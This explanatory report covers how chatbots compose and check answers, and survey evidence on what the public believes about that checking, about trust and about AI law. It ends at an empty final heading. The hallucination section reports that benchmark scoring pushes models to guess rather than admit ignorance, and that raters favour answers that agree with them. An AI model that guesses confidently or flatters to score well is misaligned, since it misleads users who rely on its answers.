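# What people think checks a chatbot's answers, and what AI companies actually do

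## How a chatbot answer is made and where a check could come

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to questions and instructions in ordinary language. The best-known one is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models, programs trained on text that write an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece by learned probabilities. OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. By early August the company's figure had passed 3 billion, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). That is the latest published daily total, and it is probably too low by now. Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users across OpenAI's products, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people send about 50%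 more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

Few of these people have any training in how a chatbot produces its replies, so most rely on folk beliefs. A folk belief is an untrained person's working idea of how a system operates, formed from use, hearsay and analogy. A surgeon or a judge can hold one about a chatbot. The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses the related term "folk theories" more widely, for a kind of explanation that experts also use.

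Four such beliefs matter here, about how the answer is made, whether anyone checks it, whether some authority approved the product before its release, and who pays when an error does damage. People can be wrong about each, either by crediting a company with checks it doesn't do or by not knowing about tests it runs. The practical worry is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer or failing to check one that was worth checking. By that definition, someone who uses a drug dose from a chatbot without looking it up has relied on the chatbot too much, even if the dose is right.

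### How the model composes an answer

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training to the public with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model has to supply the next word, and at first its output is close to random. After each attempt, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its output, to raise the probability of likely continuations such as "right" or "around". After this process has repeated over millions of sentences, the finished model consists of the weights and the code that uses them.

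When a user asks something, the model takes in the question and the earlier conversation and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Many products pick at random among the likely tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. A reviewer who has verified the answer one person received therefore knows rather little about the answer another person will get to the same question.

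OpenAI also says that its models keep no copies of their training text. That is a fair description of ordinary answers, though Lin points out that models can reproduce snippets of that text, especially famous passages and boilerplate. In either case, the model does not look facts up in a store of vetted statements. Lin cites user studies in which people think a chatbot is searching for an answer when it is generating one.

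The method works well for anything that follows a pattern and less well for isolated facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn. A false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

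Kalai and colleagues, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, argue that errors of this sort follow from the statistics of training. They imagine all the plausible statements on some subject, divided into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then use the model as a sorter, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The sorter faces a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. How often it fails there sets a floor under how often the model writes errors of its own:

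error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are around that threshold, and the paper argues that it is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write many false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays after this stage, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

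A model could answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, and later training could teach it to. But developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know", so developers who tune their models for these scores will get models that guess.

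*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every large language model will hallucinate on at least some possible inputs. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens with the questions people actually ask, so errors could still become rare. But it suggests that companies should aim to manage and disclose errors, since they cannot promise to eliminate them.

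### What changes when the chatbot searches the web

Someone who asks ChatGPT for Kalai's birthday today may get an answer based on a search. OpenAI enables search by default, and ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. The software first rewrites the question as one or more search queries. In OpenAI's example, a question about the latest cancer drugs aimed at a target named CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". The software sends the queries to a search provider and may send more specific ones after the first results arrive. It then adds the retrieved text to the model's input alongside the question. The model still writes its reply token by token, but the probabilities now depend on those pages too. This practice of having the model write from documents it has just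 retrieved, often with links to them, is called grounding.

Grounding helps a good deal. Lin reports that retrieval improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by between 32.6% and 49.0% on the FreshQA benchmark. But the answer depends on what the search finds. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes an experiment in which Lewis and colleagues had a model search a 2016 copy of Wikipedia. It correctly identified 70% of the world leaders in office in 2016, but 4% of those in office in 2018.

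The writing step can also introduce errors even when the documents are good. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns that ChatGPT can misunderstand a source, mix details from several, misquote, or fill a gap with something that only sounds plausible. A link shows the reader where to look, but the page may not support the sentence, so OpenAI asks users to open the source and check. If the chatbot hasn't searched, the answer comes from the model's weights alone. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises users to look for cited sources, or for the search icon in the input bar, to tell whether ChatGPT searched.

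### Testing the model and checking the answer

Checking a chatbot can mean testing the model or checking a particular answer, and much of the confusion about chatbots comes from mixing up the two. Testing the model means measuring how it does on a sample of questions, usually before release. This gives an overall rate, such as the share of answers that are wrong, but doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong. Checking an answer means comparing it with evidence, before or after a user sees it, to judge whether it is right.

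Quality control can happen at four points, starting with human ratings during training. A model trained only to predict text is not yet a good assistant, so companies train it further on people's judgments. Türkoğlu describes how Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired labelers wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers the model had produced. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. The language model then generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training software adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

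This did reduce errors. InstructGPT hallucinated at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for the older GPT-3, though the researchers counted any information absent from the supplied text, whether or not it was false. The method is limited because the raters, about 40 people who mostly spoke English, recorded which answer they preferred. Türkoğlu states that matching people's preferences does not establish truthfulness, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. Humans did review ChatGPT's answers, but those answers came from a model still in training and did not include the one a user receives.

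Tests before release are the second opportunity for a check. The company runs the finished model through benchmarks and other trials and reports the results in a system card, a document published with a new model that describes its tests and known limits. A score can make a model look better than it is if the training text already contained the test questions, or if another model graded the answers badly, and Türkoğlu advises readers to look out for both. The same model can also have quite different error rates with and without search, as the FreshQA result shows, so Lin insists that evaluators test the whole product in the configuration people use. Even a flawless test gives only an error rate, which can't show whether a particular answer is right.

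Once a chatbot is in use, automatic runtime filters can block or change a user's request or the answer the user is about to read. In the official app for DeepSeek-R1, Lin explains, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A filter built to catch forbidden or dangerous subjects is not designed to catch factual errors such as a wrong birthday. Filters for accuracy are conceivable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so a company could in principle hold back or flag the answers in which its model has least confidence. This is harder to do for open-ended answers, which may contain a dozen claims each.

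The last possible check is a correction after a user complains. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* asks users who get an unrelated answer to press the thumbs-down button. This works only if the user notices that something is wrong, and people who ask a question because they do not know the answer will have trouble noticing. The model's weights stay fixed while the product is in use, so a complaint can improve the model itself only when the company trains it again, although the company can adjust filters and other surrounding software sooner.

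No person checks an answer against evidence at any of these points before the user reads it. OpenAI leaves that to the user, and its help page on truthfulness recommends treating ChatGPT as a first draft and verifying quotations, data and technical information elsewhere.

### Why a company cannot simply read everything: an illustrative calculation

Suppose a chatbot gives one billion answers a day and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one. These figures are invented for illustration, and two minutes is probably too little for a legal or medical question but more than enough for a request to shorten an email. A reviewer working eight hours could check 240 answers, so checking all of them would take about 4.2 million reviewers every day of the week. At the 3 billion messages a day that OpenAI announced in 2025, with one answer to each, it would take 12.5 million. Users would also have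 to wait for a reviewer before they got their replies.

Estimating the error rate takes little work by comparison. Suppose 5% of the billion answers are wrong, and the company has reviewers check 10,000 drawn at random. The standard error of the estimate is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.22 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the company can place the true rate within about 0.4 points of its estimate. Forty-two reviewers can do the work in a day. The margin would hardly change if the chatbot gave ten billion answers, because when the sample is such a small fraction of the whole, precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample.

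So a company can truthfully report, with excellent evidence, that its chatbot is right 95% of the time. But 50 million wrong answers have still gone out, and reviewers checking the random sample have found about 500 of them. The company could improve on a random sample by sending reviewers the answers most likely to do harm, but reviewing even 1% of a day's answers would take about 42,000 people.

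## What the public thinks produces and checks an answer

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. They weighted the sample to match the adult population and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Searchlight's analysis dealt mainly with attitudes to AI, but it released the whole dataset. In *How do people think AI works?*, the education researcher Mishra (2026) analysed the responses to the questions about how chatbots function.

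Respondents chose among four descriptions. Forty-five percent said the chatbot is "looking up the exact answer in a database", and 28% said it is "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Mishra counts only the guessing description as right. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing that description and 44% choosing the database. That isn't very surprising, since an answer from a database would look the same on the screen as one composed on the spot.

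The four shares add up to 100%, so either Searchlight offered no "don't know" option or the published figures leave out people who chose it. Some respondents must have picked at random. If they split evenly over the four options, they made up at most 24% of the sample, because only 6% chose the human writer. Subtracting 6 points from each option leaves 39% for the database, 22% for guessing words and 15% for the script. But people who don't know probably avoid the human writer, which sounds silly, and favor the database, which sounds sensible. So some of the 45% who chose the database had only a mild hunch and had perhaps never thought about the question before.

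People knew much more about what chatbots are for. According to Mishra, 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. When Searchlight asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% chose the right answer, that they process huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. A third thought programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. The last belief has some basis, since labelers wrote sample answers for InstructGPT, but the finished chatbot doesn't pick its replies from them.

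Searchlight also asked what it means for an AI system to hallucinate. 51% knew that it means making things up, while 21% thought the AI "creates images in its mind" and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. People can know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing the jargon for it, so Mishra goes too far in concluding that half the public doesn't know AI can invent things. Mishra also finds it surprising that 52% of people who don't use chatbots answered correctly, compared with 49% of people who do, but a three-point gap is within sampling error for groups of this size.

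Searchlight did not ask respondents whether they think a chatbot's answers are checked. Together, 66% chose the database or the script, both of which involve text that exists before anyone asks the question. Someone could have checked that text in advance, as an editor checks an encyclopedia entry, which is impossible if the chatbot composes its answer on the spot. But respondents who chose the database may have been picturing the whole unvetted internet, and those who correctly chose the guessing description may still suppose that staff or software review the answer before it appears. The 66% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of people who believe answers are checked.

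Mishra suspects that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will trust those answers more than they should. That is plausible, but a single poll of beliefs can't establish whether the belief causes the trust.

### Why "guessing words" is an incomplete answer

The option that Mishra marks as correct has problems too. Lin lists "just autocomplete" among the six misconceptions because it mistakes how developers train a model for how the finished product behaves. A product can run searches or database queries that the model initiates, sometimes several in a row. Lin stresses that every step is still next-token prediction, but the product as a whole also looks up information.

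Suppose a person asks ChatGPT when a museum closes on Sundays, and a web search finds the museum's page. The description "looking up the exact answer in a database" is wrong about the exact answer, because the model writes the sentence itself and may misread the page. But "guessing what words should come next" leaves out the search, which is the main reason the reply is likely to be right. For the interviews described in *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, defined AI search chatbots such as ChatGPT as tools that answer questions "using selected sources". A respondent who had seen links under an answer had decent grounds for choosing the database description. The word "guessing" may also have put people off, because in everyday speech a guess is something one has little reason to believe, while a model's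 next word can be close to certain.

The 45% therefore overstates how many people are simply mistaken, though nobody can say by how much. A fairer question would have included an option such as "it writes new text, sometimes after searching the web". Even that option would describe only where the answer comes from, because a chatbot can fetch a page without comparing its finished answer with it.

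### British surveys on sources, trust and noticed errors

British pollsters have asked more about sources and trust than about mechanism. The consumer organization Which? reported in 2025 that 34% of respondents to its survey believe AI draws on authoritative sources. The polling company Yonder ran the survey online for Which? between 10 and 14 September 2025, with a nationally representative sample of 4,189 adults. The press release doesn't include the wording of the question or make clear who answered it. In the same release, Which? reports that 17% of "people surveyed" rely on AI for financial advice, but its fuller account, *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, shows that only the 2,092 people who search with AI answered that question. If the 34% has the same base, it represents about 710 people, or 17% of the whole sample, compared with about 1,420 people if everyone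 answered.

Either way, the belief is about what goes into an answer. A chatbot could draw on the National Health Service website and still garble the information, and Which?'s own testers found tools that misread reputable sources. Whether the belief is true can also vary from answer to answer, depending on whether the chatbot searched and what it found.

Many users in the Which? survey had doubts about AI search tools. Only 30% thought the tools were independent or unbiased to a reasonable or great extent, and 55% thought they were unbiased only to some extent or not at all. Forty-seven percent trusted the results to a reasonable or great extent, rising to 64% among people who used the tools at least a few times a week. One daily user told Which? that finding the tools useful "doesn't mean I trust their output implicitly".

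*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, Oxford Internet Institute, July 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults about their trust in chatbots. Each person was asked about two of six topics, so roughly 670 people answered on any one topic. Between 63% and 71% trusted the accuracy of chatbots at least somewhat on public services, climate change, legal matters, health and elections, compared with 38% on personal relationships. Regular use was more strongly associated with trust than anything else the survey measured. The odds that a weekly user trusted chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other respondents, depending on the topic.

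Enock and Margetts's trust figures for their whole sample are probably too high, because chatbot users seem to be overrepresented in it and they trust chatbots more than non-users do. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a platform where volunteers take surveys on a first-come, first-served basis, and matched the sample to the population on age, gender and region. But 93% of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. In their sample, 59% had a degree, and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good. Enock and Margetts say that their figures for overall use are unlikely to represent the country.

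They also never asked why people trust a source, but their rankings suggest that checking is not the main reason. On health, 97% of respondents trusted experts at least somewhat, 82% trusted online search, 67% chatbots and only 42% newspapers and television. This sample trusted chatbots more than news organizations, even though editors generally read a news story before it goes out and no one reads a chatbot's answer first. The British public as a whole may trust chatbots less. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* asked people to rate sources from 0 to 10, and only 14% gave chatbots a 6 or higher, compared with 46% for television news. Among people who used AI for facts every day, however, 43% gave chatbots at least a 6, the same share as for broadsheet newspapers. The heavy users on Prolific are probably more like that group than like the average Briton.

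Americans seem wary too. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21% of Americans think they can trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Much of the difference between surveys comes from how the questions are worded.

| Who asked | Who answered | What counted as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | UK users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, asked about that tool | A fair amount or a lot | 70–72% |
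| Enock and Margetts | UK adults on Prolific, five factual topics | At least somewhat | 63–71% |
| Which? | UK users of AI search, asked about such tools in general | To a reasonable or great extent | 47% |
| Quinnipiac University | US adults | Most or almost all of the time | 21% |
| YouGov | British adults | 6 or more out of 10 | 14% |

Which? got answers more than 20 points apart within the same survey by naming a particular tool and changing the scale. In Quinnipiac's survey, 49% said they could trust AI "only some of the time". Adding them to the 21% gives 70%, close to what Enock and Margetts found with "at least somewhat". People may well have much the same lukewarm attitude in all these surveys. They could hold it because they believe someone checks the answers, because they have had good experiences or because they trust themselves to spot mistakes, and none of these questions distinguishes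 between those reasons.

People who are confident that they can spot a chatbot's mistakes can only count the ones they notice. YouGov found that 23% of Britons who use AI to find facts encounter hallucinations very or fairly often, 33% encounter them infrequently or rarely, and 17% have never noticed AI being wrong or making things up. Among those who look for facts with AI every day, 33% notice errors often and 11% have never noticed any.

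Those 11% have almost certainly received wrong answers. Suppose that only one answer in a hundred is wrong and that errors fall at random. A person who asks one factual question a day would then have less than a 3% chance (0.99 to the power of 365) of going a year without an error. If one answer in twenty were wrong, the chance of avoiding an error would fall below 1% after a hundred questions. Someone who has used a chatbot daily for a long time and never seen a mistake has most likely missed some, and the apparent lack of errors then looks like evidence that the product is reliable. YouGov's trust figures are consistent with this. Among people who use AI for facts, 21% of those who often encounter hallucinations rated their trust in chatbots at 6 or higher, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never encounter them. The link could also run the other way, since people who trust chatbots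 less presumably look harder for errors.

### The analogies people use and where they come from

Surveys with fixed options can only count the explanations that the pollster thought to list. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) instead used focus groups to find out how laypeople explain chatbots in their own words. Participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it works, what sort of character it has, and what to expect from it. They built these theories by interpreting terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", by drawing conclusions from their own chats, and by comparing the chatbot with familiar objects. The theories then shaped how they used chatbots.

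Someone who takes the term "learning" literally might think that correcting a chatbot today will improve its answer to a stranger tomorrow, although the model's weights stay fixed while the product is in use. Comparisons with familiar objects matter more for beliefs about checking than terms like this do, because people already know what safeguards those objects have.

The search engine is the most obvious comparison for a chatbot, and everyday use encourages it. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found that seeking information had become the main use of AI across the countries it surveyed, with weekly use for that purpose more than doubling in a year to 24%. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of Americans, 60% had used AI to "look up the answer to a question", compared with 40% who had used it to clarify a complex topic. The phrase "look up" is YouGov's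 own, and it implies that the AI retrieves an existing answer. Search engines now also put AI-written text above their ordinary results, and Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) found that 60% of US adults read it at least sometimes. The companies also describe AI answers in terms of search. Microsoft told Which? that Copilot answers questions by "distilling information from multiple web sources into a single response", and Google described its AI Overviews as "backed by top web results".

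Other people picture a collection that somebody has put together. For *Where Information Comes From*, the research center CNTI (the Center for News, Technology & Innovation) interviewed Americans and Indians who use chatbots at least weekly and follow the news. One Indian interviewee calls chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information stored by humans. People pictured the internet in a similar way before chatbots. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites research from 2008 in which undergraduates saw the internet as a "huge information resource", with no sense of the infrastructure underneath. A library or an encyclopedia has staff who decide what goes in, and some people think about this when they judge a chatbot. In *Do we trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, a focus group and interview study, perceived gatekeeping was one of the main things participants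 considered when deciding whether to trust an online source. Not all of them trusted ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia. The study had only 14 participants, so it can show that some people reason this way but not how many do.

Finally, people talk about chatbots as if they were knowledgeable people. CNTI's interviewees often spoke of what chatbots "know", "understand" or "think". For some this was only shorthand, but others assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so its answer must reflect them correctly. Among weekly users in Enock and Margetts' survey, 86% said that conversations with chatbots feel at least slightly human-like, although only 5% said they feel completely human-like. Lin traces some of this to the language around the technology. Computer science papers increasingly describe AI in human terms, news coverage amplifies this language,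 and human-like cues in a chatbot's interface change how accurate people judge it to be.

It is harder to establish whether people go further and regard the chatbot as an expert. About a fifth of AI search users told Which? that they often or always use it as a substitute for advice from a healthcare professional, including 30% of those aged 18 to 34. But someone might do this because a doctor's appointment is expensive or weeks away, without believing that the chatbot has anything like a doctor's expertise.

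The closest thing on record to a belief that chatbot answers are checked concerns links. Most of CNTI's interviewees in both countries treated the presence of sources as proof that an answer was accurate. Typically they opened the list of sources or hovered over the links, saw names they respected, and judged the answer by those names. Few clicked through every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". This treats a possible check as one that someone has already done. That is reasonable enough with a popular encyclopedia entry, where a critical reader has probably already come across any error. But a chatbot may have written its answer for one person a few seconds ago, so nobody else will open the links if that person doesn't.

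CNTI deliberately gives no percentages because it chose its interviewees for variety. They were regular users who follow the news, so people who avoid chatbots, or use them only for recipes, may reason differently.

### How users explain a false answer

People's explanations of a chatbot's mistakes can reveal how they think it produces answers. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students three open questions, including whether they knew why language models hallucinate. Fifty-two attempted an explanation, though nine of them said they were unsure. Most pointed to the way these systems generate text, which is broadly right. But many described AI as a "research engine" that makes something up when it cannot find the answer in its "database". One student wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece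 of data". Others blamed a bug in the code or a badly written prompt.

The result from Searchlight's general sample is less surprising if even computer engineering students near the end of their degree picture a database. The students' version is also cleverer than the survey option because it allows for errors. In their version, the chatbot looks things up when it can and invents things when it can't. This is decent practical advice, since models do make more mistakes on facts that were rare in their training text, such as the birthdays of little-known people. But a student who believes that the database covers a well-known topic has no reason to check an answer about it, though the model composes that answer in the same way and can get it wrong too. The theory also leaves out the case where a chatbot finds the right document and misquotes it.

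How the same students caught errors shows how loosely people use the word "check". A little under half of their comments about catching errors described some form of verification. Of those, 70% involved comparing the answer with something else, such as lecture slides, a textbook or the result of running the code. The other 30% involved asking the same model the question again, or asking it for a source or how confident it was. Repeating the question can help, because an answer that changes each time is probably a guess. But a model can also repeat the same mistake, and a source it names may not exist. Invented or incorrect citations were the most common problem the students reported to Shoufan and Esmaeil.

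People without technical training may explain errors quite differently. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* describes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react when a model produces nonsense. Those with a background in computer science, or long experience with chatbots, treated it as an error and carried on. Novices tended to see the model acting on its own, and found it uncanny or frightening. Neither reaction suggests that people thought a safeguard had failed, whereas someone who believed that a company reviews each answer might ask how this one got through. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers were not studying beliefs about review.

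Errors also don't seem to put people off chatbots for long. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), a study of 192 people, found that false answers did not lead to blanket mistrust. Participants adjusted their trust to the context, drawing on past experience, knowledge of the subject and intuition. More than half of CNTI's interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information, though few could describe a case, and they kept using chatbots. They tended to verify an answer when it clashed with what they already thought or when a lot was at stake.

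Checking more carefully when the stakes are high is sensible. Relying on intuition is riskier, because hallucinations are plausible by nature, and people who know the least about a subject are the least able to sense an error. Readers will usually accept a wrong answer that agrees with what they already think.

### The question that pollsters have not asked

As of December 2026, no published survey appears to ask people directly whether AI companies check a chatbot's answers. The evidence above is indirect and comes from questions about how chatbots work, their sources, trust in them and mistakes people have noticed. A survey could fill this gap at little cost, but the question would need careful wording. "Do AI companies check their chatbots' answers?" could refer to checks that companies do or to checks that they don't. A respondent who says yes may be thinking of the tests that companies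 do run before release.

A better question would ask whether a particular answer was checked before the user saw it: "Think of the last factual answer you got from ChatGPT. Before you saw it, did anyone or anything compare it with evidence to find out whether it was true?" The options could be a person, an automatic system, both, neither, and don't know. "Don't know" is necessary because many of Searchlight's respondents were probably guessing. The pollster should name the product, because automatic safeguards differ between products, and should add that blocking dangerous or offensive material doesn't count. A separate question could ask whether the company measured how often the chatbot is wrong before releasing it. Together, the two questions would distinguish people who believe in a nonexistent check on each answer from people who have never heard of the testing companies do before release.

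Some people may think that companies spot-check answers, and a yes-or-no question would miss that belief. The pollster could ask how many of every 1,000 answers an employee reads before the user does. It would also help to ask half the sample the main question about an answer with links and the other half about an answer without them, since CNTI's interviews suggest that much of people's reassurance comes from links. The pollster could also copy Enock and Margetts' method of asking about several sources side by side. If 30% of people think that somebody checks a chatbot's answers, that would suggest a belief specific to chatbots if only 5% think the same of ordinary search results, but a more general belief if 30% do.

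## What the public thinks the law requires and who it holds responsible

People who know nothing about how a company tests its chatbot may still assume that the law requires testing, or that they could claim compensation if a wrong answer cost them money. Pollsters have often asked about AI and the law, but mostly about what the rules should be and who should be blamed when something goes wrong. The answers don't show what people think the law already requires. Someone who wants the government to test chatbots may believe that it already does, believe that it doesn't, or never have thought about it.

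### How many people know of any AI law

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found that 83% of the people they surveyed were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. They surveyed 48,340 adults online in 47 countries, a little over a thousand in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne, where the researchers work, funded the study with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG.

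Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. The European Union, which includes the Czech Republic, had already adopted a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, so nearly all the Czech respondents were unaware of an existing law. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) also cites work by Magistro and colleagues suggesting that the public knows little about initiatives like the AI Act. Americans who knew of no AI law were less mistaken, since Congress had passed nothing comparable. These figures are self-reported, and some of the 49% in China may have assumed a law existed without being able to describe one.

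The table shows the overall results alongside those for the US, China and Australia. The US and China results come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's summaries for each country, and the Australian results come from Melbourne Business School's account.

| | US | Australia | China | All 47 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know of any AI law, regulation or policy | 11% | 10% | 49% | 17% |
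| Think current safeguards are adequate | 29% | 30% | 69% | 43% |
| Have relied on AI output at work without evaluating it | 58% | 57% | 78% | 66% |

The second row averages agreement with four statements: that regulation of AI is adequate, that current law helps make AI safe to use, that sufficient governance processes protect against problems, and that there are enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable. In the sample, 17% knew of a law or policy. Even if all of them agreed with the statements, at least another 26% of the sample must have agreed without knowing of one.

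That is more reasonable than it sounds. Few people could name the law that requires restaurant inspections, but they are right to assume that there is one. Some respondents may also have been thinking of companies' own precautions, which would fit the statements about governance processes and safeguards. Still, many people probably come to believe that some authority has approved a chatbot because they know that regulators inspect restaurants and approve medicines, and they suppose that something similar must happen with a product that a billion people use.

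Opinions about the safeguards don't seem to follow changes in the law very closely. In Germany, the share who thought them adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, the period in which the EU adopted the AI Act. With so few people aware of any law, most Germans can't have been judging the Act itself, but they may have reasonably concluded that AI was advancing faster than the rules.

People who think the safeguards are adequate tend to trust AI more. The correlation is 0.67, which is very strong for survey data. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, belief in safeguards and confidence in institutions together predicted trust better than knowledge of AI, expected benefits or perceived risks did. We would expect this if people trust chatbots because they think somebody is supervising the companies, but general optimism about technology or a habit of agreeing with survey statements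 would produce the same pattern. Gillespie and colleagues warn against reading cause and effect into their results.

The last row of the table covers only employees who use AI at work, and it counts anyone who has ever relied on AI output without evaluating it. The 66% combines 24% of these employees who said they do this rarely and 42% who do it at least sometimes. China has the highest figures for both reliance and faith in safeguards, but three countries are far too few to establish a link. AI is also a more routine part of work in China, where 93% of employees use it, compared with 66% in the US, so Chinese workers have probably had more chances to skip a check.

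### What people think the law already covers

British regulators have come closest to asking people what the law does now. *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), reports an online survey of 4,000 UK adults from January 2025. The forum brings together the UK's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. A third of respondents believed that the UK does not regulate generative AI at all. This is an overstatement, since general laws such as those on data protection also apply to AI products, but it is the opposite of believing that an authority has approved those products. Fewer than a third were confident that the UK regulates generative AI well.

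The survey also described hypothetical cases in which an AI tool's error caused financial harm. Few respondents expected compensation to be available, so the belief that the company will pay for a wrong answer seems to be uncommon in Britain, at least for financial losses. Some people may think the law gives them no claim, while others may think they have a claim but would never get money out of a large technology company.

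The people most comfortable with generative AI were considerably more likely to expect good regulation. The DRCF's researchers call the most enthusiastic group, 18% of the sample, "Confident Embracers". Most of them trust AI output mostly or completely for personal use, and one in ten does nothing to verify it. If mistaken beliefs about oversight lead people to skip checks, the effect is probably in this group and would not show up in an average for the whole public.

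Some people wrongly believe that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protects what they tell a chatbot. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month. Seven of them thought that HIPAA covered their conversations. The law applies to certain healthcare organizations and their business associates, and most chatbot companies are neither. One participant reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should also have "all the same procedures and laws, like HIPAA". Another had signed confidentiality papers with every therapist and assumed that ChatGPT's terms, which users accept with a click, contained something equivalent.

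Both had compared the chatbot to a therapist and assumed it had the same legal duties. The interviews dealt with privacy, and Kwesi and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone is legally responsible for bad advice. Somebody who reasons this way might well think a chatbot must also meet a therapist's standard of care, but that is a guess. We also can't tell from seven people out of 21 how common the belief about HIPAA is, especially among people who only ask chatbots for recipes or help with emails.

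### What people want the law to require

There is much more data on the rules people would like. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 70% said that AI needs regulation, including a majority in every country except India, where 48% did. The researchers also asked whether each of eight assurances would make respondents more willing to trust an AI system. The most popular was a right to opt out of having one's data used, at 86%. Monitoring of accuracy and reliability, human power to correct or override the system, staff training, and laws or policies on responsible use each got 84%. Adherence to international standards got 83%, clear accountability 82%, and assurance by an independent third party 74%, the lowest of the eight.

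KPMG sells assurance services and advice on AI governance, so it could benefit from a finding that organizations can win trust with assurance. The Melbourne researchers say they worked independently, and third-party assurance, the item closest to KPMG's business, scored lowest. A bigger problem is that the question encourages people to agree. Hardly anyone would say that monitoring a system's accuracy makes them trust it less, and the other seven results are so close together that many respondents may have agreed to everything on the list.

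The popular assurance about accuracy is also weaker than it may sound to respondents, because a company can monitor its error rate without checking the answer a particular user receives.

Polls from 2026 show even greater support for mandatory testing. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 US adults, found that 89% would require independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. The same share would make companies publish their safety test results, and 80% would let the federal government block a system that poses a risk.

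Support from 89% of Americans doesn't show that they know such a review isn't compulsory, because people also support rules they believe are already in place. Most would presumably support requiring safety inspections of elevators, for example. The figure also doesn't show that nearly everyone has a settled opinion, since the published results for these questions contain no "don't know" category. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge whether a model is safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

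### Whom people blame for a wrong answer

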